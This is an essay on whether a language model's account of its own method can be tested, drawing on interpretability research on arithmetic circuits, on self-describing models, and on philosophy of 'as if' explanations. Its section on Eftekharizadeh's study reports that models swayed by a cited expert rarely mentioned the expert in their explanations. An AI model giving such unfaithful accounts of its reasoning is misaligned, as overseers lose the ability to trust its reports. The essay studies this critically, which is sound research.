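Researchers have had more success with networks trained only to do arithmetic. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers on sums of up to 15 digits, subtractions, or both. They included extra examples with long chains of carries, which early versions had often got wrong. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten mistakes per million questions.

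A transformer that writes its answer from left to right has to compute whether a carry will reach the leftmost column before it writes the other digits. The networks do this by sorting the columns into three groups. If the digits in a column add up to 10 or more, the column produces a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, it does not. If they add up to exactly 9, it produces a carry only if it receives one. In 555+448, the ones digits add up to 13 and the digits in each of the other two columns add up to 9, so the carry passes all the way to the left, and the answer is 1003.

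In four of the networks, the researchers swapped internal states and confirmed that the carry affects the answer. Changing only the carry that decided a digit changed that digit, while swaps that left this carry the same did not. An automated search also found the parts that the algorithm needs in all 27 accurate networks that could add. When the researchers disabled everything outside the identified parts of one five-digit network, it kept 94% of its accuracy. It kept none when they instead left a random selection of the same size active.

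Several attention heads in these networks delivered the same carry, so no single part was essential. A researcher who disabled one head at a time could therefore have missed a carry that the network was using, which is another reason for caution about Dalton's negative results.

If one of these networks could describe its method, it would be right to say that it carried but wrong to say that it added the ones first and then moved left, as schools teach. But the result doesn't show how a large language model adds. The networks have two to four layers and about 10 million parameters, and Quirke and colleagues don't claim that their findings transfer.

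According to Dalton, Zhong and colleagues found several distinct algorithms for the same task in small transformers in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023).

### More than one explanation of the same network

Even with complete access to a network, researchers may find that more than one explanation fits. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) describe two ways to look for an explanation. Researchers can propose an algorithm and search the network for states that match its steps, or they can find the parts that matter for a task and work out what those parts do. According to Sun and Toneva, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that neither approach leads to a unique answer, because one algorithm can match several sets of parts and one set of parts can match several algorithms.

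In the apartment example, a network might store 101 for an apartment. Strategy A could use this as three separate answers, and strategy B could use it as a score of 5 in binary. To tell which strategy the network uses, researchers would have to find out what it does with 101 next, such as whether it stops comparing at the first digit that differs.

Having more than one explanation of a network is less of a problem when checking a stated strategy. If two complete explanations both include a carry that determines the tens digit, a tester doesn't need to choose between them to confirm that the network carried.

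Sun and Toneva also tried to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to detect duplicates. They built a network for each algorithm and made 100 variants of it that kept the same algorithm. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate.

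One method compares the internal states of two networks and their variants. If the networks share an algorithm, a variant of one should be about as similar to the other network as to its own original. The resulting score, from 0 to 1, was high for networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. So networks that give nearly identical answers can have internal states that differ in ways that reflect their algorithms. A tester might be able to compare a model with a network built to use the stated strategy, but the method has not yet passed a test this clear on large models, where nobody knows the true algorithm.

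### Training models to describe their internal states

Researchers can also train a model to describe what happens inside it, using the results of interventions as the correct answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In one task, the trained copy had to predict whether replacing an internal state of the original model with one from another prompt would change the original model's answer, and what that answer would be. For example, replacing a state from "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of" may change the answer from France to Italy.

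The trained copy was completely right 64.0% of the time, compared with 5.0% for Qwen before this training. The low starting score suggests that, at least in this small model, untrained statements about internal states are very unreliable. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same results from Qwen, reached 54.1%, so most of the improvement didn't require a model to describe itself. A model could predict many of these results from factual knowledge alone, such as knowing that Rome is in Italy.

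Qwen's advantage of about 10 points could still come from some access to its own workings. Li and colleagues found similar advantages when models described which inputs activate a feature and when they predicted the effect of removing a hint. But a model doesn't seem to need to be the same as the one it describes, since Llama-3-8B learned to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. Li and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from having similar internal states.

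These descriptions match a model's procedure more closely than ordinary explanations do, because their training data comes from experiments that change the model's internal states. They are still predictions of what an experiment would show. Li and colleagues recommend checking them with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, use a different check. One copy of a model writes a short English description of an internal state, and a second copy tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy do this accurately. Šekrst and Geld argue that this reward measures whether a description identifies a state, not whether it correctly explains what the state does.

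Suppose the description is "active when the ones digits add up to 10 or more, so that the model can add 1 to the tens". The second copy may need only the first half. The rebuilt state might be just as accurate if the second half were deleted or replaced with a false purpose, such as checking whether the answer is odd. In Dalton's model, the first half of such a description could be true of some state even if the second half were false.

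The method's developers have evidence that some descriptions reflect what a state does. When Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, a description indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit". The developers changed that word to "mouse", rebuilt the state from both versions of the description, and used the difference to alter the model's own state. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. The support for the claim about planning comes from this intervention, not from how well the description rebuilt the state. The developers advise treating the descriptions as hypotheses to verify in other ways.

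### What would count against such a description

Eftekharizadeh asked what evidence could show that an explanation written after an answer draws on whatever caused the answer. In the experiments, each multiple-choice question included a sentence saying an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. Three small models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often when the sentence was included. Yet in three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert.

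To test whether the explanations drew on the expert's opinion anyway, Eftekharizadeh copied a model's internal states from the stage where it answered into the stage where it explained its answer. This changed the model's predictions of the explanation's opening by 0.194 on the study's scale. But copying states from a version in which the expert favored a different wrong option changed them by 0.189. Copying any state would therefore have had almost the same effect, whichever option the expert had named.

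Another test used a direction in the internal states that closely tracked which option the expert had named. In one model, altering the states along this direction affected the explanation stage more than altering them along a comparable random direction. But when Eftekharizadeh repeated the whole fitting process with the options scrambled, the resulting direction, which contained no information about the expert's choice, still produced 61% to 76% of the effect.

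Eftekharizadeh proposes comparing every positive result with a control that goes through the same process without the information in question, and counting only the excess over the control. If the excess is too small, the conclusion is only that the influence is "not established", since it might run through a part of the model that the experiment didn't touch.

A fourth model met the standard on one measure, but Eftekharizadeh gives two reasons why this is weak evidence. The alterations along the real direction differed in size from those along the control directions. Also, changing which option the expert favored changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining, so the model may have been responding to the disagreement.

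## Does the procedure matter if the answers never differ?

Suppose a model passes every prediction test that anyone will ever give it. Someone who only needs its answers may not care how it gets them. Economists and philosophers have long argued over whether such a person is missing anything, usually with people rather than models in mind.

### Acting "as if"

In 1953, the economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by whether its predictions are accurate enough, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. One of his examples is an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he or she knows the formulas for the best path of each ball, judges the angles by eye, and does the calculations instantly. Nobody believes players really do this. The predictions work because someone who couldn't somehow get much the same results wouldn't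 be an expert. Friedman thought businesses likewise behave as if they had calculated how to maximize their expected returns, because those that fall far short tend not to survive.

A tester could use the same argument to defend the theory that Claude adds by carrying. Training made Claude's sums correct, and carrying gives correct sums, so Claude adds as if it carried. Mayne and colleagues are similarly practical. They score explanations by prediction because people mainly want to know how a model will treat similar cases.

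Friedman gave little weight to people's accounts of their own methods. He wrote that asking business people what affects their decisions tests an economic theory about as well as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long tests a theory of longevity. His argument supports using carrying to predict Claude's sums, which requires no claim about Claude's steps, but it doesn't support Claude's claim that it carried the 1.

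Another of Friedman's examples shows where "as if" theories can fail. The leaves on a tree are arranged as if each one sought the most sunlight and could move instantly to any free spot. Friedman preferred the ordinary explanation, that leaves grow better where there is more sun, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests. The two explanations make different predictions if someone builds a wall beside a full-grown tree. Leaves that could move would be on the sunny side at once, while real leaves take time to die off and grow. Friedman could reply that the "as if" theory doesn't cover that case, since part of any theory is a statement of the circumstances in which it works. But knowing how leaves grow helps us find out what those circumstances are.

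### Quine's doubt and Chomsky's answer

Quine doubted that it made sense to say that native speakers follow one grammar rather than another that yields the same sentences. Their speech fits both grammars, but only in the way that the motion of falling bodies fits a physical law, which describes the motion but does not guide it.

Quine also posed a dilemma for linguists who thought one grammar was the real one. If every rival is hopelessly complicated, linguists can choose the simplest grammar that fits without claiming anything about what is in speakers' minds. If some rivals are manageable, linguists need evidence to choose between them, and Quine didn't think they had explained what that evidence would be. Linguists could still divide sentences into parts because the divisions help them work out further sentences. Similarly, a tester can write down carries to work out a model's next answers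 without supposing the model computes carries.

Chomsky replied in 1975 that Quine had overlooked the difference between a rule that explains what people do, even if they aren't conscious of it, and the many other rules that their behavior merely conforms to. In a 1992 passage quoted in *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)*, he described a person's grammar as a property of the brain and accepted that different internal grammars might in principle generate the same structures. He added that people may be born with such tight limits on the grammars they can learn that this never happens.

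Brain recordings could be evidence about such a grammar. Chomsky cited a study in which the brain's electrical activity differed between normal expressions and four kinds of deviant ones, such as those that break a rule about how words form phrases. But he thought theories of grammar already had much better support than theories of the brain, so a match mostly showed that the recordings were measuring something real. Researchers who study language models, by contrast, can record and alter any internal state of an open model, but they have no well-supported theory of its procedure to compare with the recordings.

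King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine adequately, and argues against it. Quine's doubt would be hard to answer if following one grammar rather than another made no observable difference, but other philosophers have proposed a difference that could be observed.

### Abilities gained and lost together

Gareth Evans made such a proposal in 1981. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes his example, a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates that combine into 100 sentences, such as one meaning "John is bald". One speaker could know the meanings of all 100 sentences as separate entries in a list, while another could know the ten names, the ten predicates and a rule for combining them. Both give every sentence the same meaning. But if the second speaker forgets the word for "bald", ten sentences become unintelligible at once,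 and learning an eleventh name makes ten new sentences intelligible. The first speaker loses and gains sentences one at a time.

We can apply the same test to addition. Suppose three models correctly answer all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The first adds column by column and carries, using memorized single-digit sums. The second combines an estimate of the total with a memorized last digit, as in the trace of Claude. The third has memorized all 10,000 sums. The table shows which sums each model would get wrong if it lost one part, counting 6+9 and 9+6 as a single memorized fact.

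| Model | What it loses | Sums affected | 36+59 | 61+92 | 41+52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | The fact 6+9 | 396 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Carrying | The step of carrying a 1 to the tens | 4,500 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Estimate and last digit | The last digit of 6+9 | 200 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Estimate and last digit | Estimates of totals from 90 to 99 | 955 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
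| All sums memorized | The entry for 36+59 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Right |

The carrying model uses 6+9 in both columns. Those digits appear in the ones column of 200 sums and the tens column of 200, with four sums, such as 66+99, counted in both groups. The estimating model uses 6+9 only to find the last digit, so it would still get 61+92 right if it could no longer add 6 and 9. It has no carrying step, but if it could no longer estimate totals in the nineties, it would give wrong answers to 405 sums that involve a carry and 550 that don't.

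All five losses affect 36+59, so that sum alone can't show which part a model has lost or how it added before the loss, but the full pattern of errors can. The three models give the same answers only while they are intact. The errors they would make after losing a part are the kind of observable difference that Quine asked for.

Martin Davies pointed out in 1987 that a pattern of losses can be misleading. Suppose a speaker stores the 100 meanings separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that need nutrients to work. If the supply to one row failed, the speaker might forget every sentence about John at once, although the memory is only a list. Davies therefore added a test of how changes spread. Heal (1994) explains in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* that Davies's account requires each rule to have its own part of the person, and that this part must help cause every conclusion that depends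 on the rule. If the person revises one of those conclusions, the others should change in a corresponding way.

Suppose we taught all three models that 6+9 is 16. The carrying model would then answer 96 to 36+59 and 163 to 61+92. The estimating model would also answer 96 to the first, but would still correctly answer 153 to the second. The model that had memorized all the sums would change only its answer to 6+9.

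*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that Davies has ruled out every trick of this kind. A machine could have a memorized list of sums and a program that updates all the related sums whenever someone corrects one. But the program would have to work out which sums depend on 6+9, so the machine would contain something like the rule for adding by columns, which it would use when learning but not when answering.

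Heal raises a different problem by imagining a person who predicts how other people's hearts will behave by unconsciously experimenting on their own heart. A change in the person's heart would alter every prediction that depended on the changed feature, just as revising a theory of the heart would. By Davies's standard, the person therefore has a tacit theory of the heart, so the standard can't distinguish using a theory from using a working example. This problem matters less for a claim such as "I carried the 1", which is true if some part of the model does the carrying, whatever form that part takes.

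Evans did not regard tacit rules as beliefs. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous can use that belief in many ways, such as avoiding the food or stopping their family from eating it, while a tacit rule of grammar is useful only for speaking and understanding. Claude's knowledge of the school method is more like a belief, since Claude can presumably use it to teach addition or check a child's homework. So even if Evans's test showed that the part of a model that adds uses carrying, the model's explanation could come from its general knowledge of arithmetic.

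### Two clocks

*On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) describes two clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one is clockwork and the other is digital. Either is fine for telling the time, but opening one won't show how the other works.

If a neural network works like a human brain, its outputs should match human data. Guest and Martin argue that researchers often reverse this, and conclude from matching data that the network works like a human brain. Researchers also tend not to count failures as evidence against that conclusion. When a tiny alteration to a photograph leads a network to label a panda as a gibbon, they usually conclude that the network needs adjusting, rather than that it never worked like a brain. A tester who counts every pass as proof of the stated strategy and excuses every failure as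 a slip makes the same mistake.

Two clocks, one of them clockwork, will show the same time as long as both keep running. If nobody winds the clockwork one, it will stop, and only someone who knows which clock is clockwork can predict which one that will be.

### What different uses require

A copy may be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij recount in *Modern Alchemy* how Europeans spent centuries trying to reproduce Chinese porcelain. One result was bone china, which contains ash from cattle bones. It makes a good thin white cup, but it would not satisfy someone who wants the Chinese recipe.

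To predict answers to more items like those already tested, a tester only needs to know how often the model's answers match those its stated strategy would give. If the answers differed on 1% of items, the model would have a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of matching on all 300 items chosen at random. So 300 matches give the tester good reason to expect differences on fewer than 1% of further items chosen in the same way. This holds even if the model's explanation is wrong about every step, provided the model and the mix of items stay the same.

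Some errors about the procedure matter for untested kinds of items. The estimating model needs an estimate within 5 of the total, because otherwise a different number with the same last digit could be closer. Suppose its estimates can be off by 2%. That is less than 4 for any sum of two numbers below 100, so the model always gets those right. For a total of 1,500, it is 30, so about six numbers with the right last digit would be close enough to the estimate. Carrying has no such limit, so a tester who wrongly believed that the model carried would expect it to handle longer numbers far better than it does. Being wrong about whether a carrying model looks up single-digit sums or counts them out would be harmless, since both methods work for numbers of any length.

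Often the tester can try the longer numbers, which is easier than studying the procedure. Knowing the procedure is most useful when people have to rely on answers they can't check first, perhaps because the situation is rare or too dangerous to stage. Friedman also accepted that success in one use doesn't guarantee success in another. A theory might predict how companies set prices without predicting whether prosecutors will find letters that prove a conspiracy. How much confidence carries over depends on how closely the two uses are related.

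A mistake about the procedure matters more when forecasting the effect of further training. Consider a model that chooses apartments by adding 4 points for a station, 2 for a balcony and 1 for allowing pets. If training raises the value of pets to 2.5 points, three of its 28 choices change. In one of them, an apartment with only a station now loses, 4 to 4.5, to one with a balcony that allows pets. A second model checks station, balcony and pets in that order and decides at the first difference, so it has no points to adjust. Training could lead it to check pets before the balcony, but that would change only two choices, and the apartment with the station would still win. The two models give identical answers before this training, so someone who is wrong about which one is being trained could easily make the wrong forecast. Even a correct description of the procedure isn't enough for a reliable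 forecast, because training adjusts many parts of a network at once and could replace the procedure.

Some uses require a true account of the procedure even if a different procedure would give the same answers. If an American lender's notice to a rejected applicant names a factor that its model never scored, the notice is inaccurate, even if a model that scored it would have rejected exactly the same people. But the lender can be wrong about how the model combined the factors without making the notice inaccurate.

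### What a benchmark score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of items that researchers use to compare models. The score shows how many items a model got right, but people usually take it to show more, such as an ability to reason mathematically. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by three American professional associations, treats such an interpretation as a claim that needs evidence. One kind it lists is "evidence based on response processes", which is evidence about how test takers arrive at their answers. For a test of mathematical reasoning, it matters whether people reason about the problems or follow a routine that works only on those items. Testers can gather this evidence by asking people about their strategies, keeping records of their work, or timing their answers.

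Language models offer similar kinds of evidence. Asking a model for its strategy produces a stated strategy, with the problems that involves. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, describe how researchers have begun to use the length of a model's written reasoning in place of timing. If a model writes more on the puzzles that take people longer, the puzzles may be hard for it for the same reasons. But Shah and colleagues warn that the text can also reflect style or instructions about format. They recommend comparing several models, including versions with parts removed, to find out which features a model needs to behave as people do.

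In one of their examples, a score supports a narrow claim but not a broader one. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test, a person looks for a pattern in a grid of shapes and chooses the missing piece. Webb and colleagues replaced the shapes with digits that stood for attributes such as type, size and color, and found that language models did about as well as people. This is evidence that the models can find relations among attributes they are given. It is weaker evidence that they could do the original task, which also requires noticing which attributes of the shapes matter. The researchers had already done that for the models.

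How wrong a tester can safely be about a model's procedure therefore depends on the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. If the skill is giving correct sums of numbers below 100, all three adding models have it, and it doesn't matter if a tester confuses one with another. If the skill is adding numbers of any size, the model that memorized those sums can get a perfect score on them without having the skill, because it has no method for any others. A tester could be wrong about many details of the carrying model's procedure and still be right that it has this skill, as long as the model does carry.
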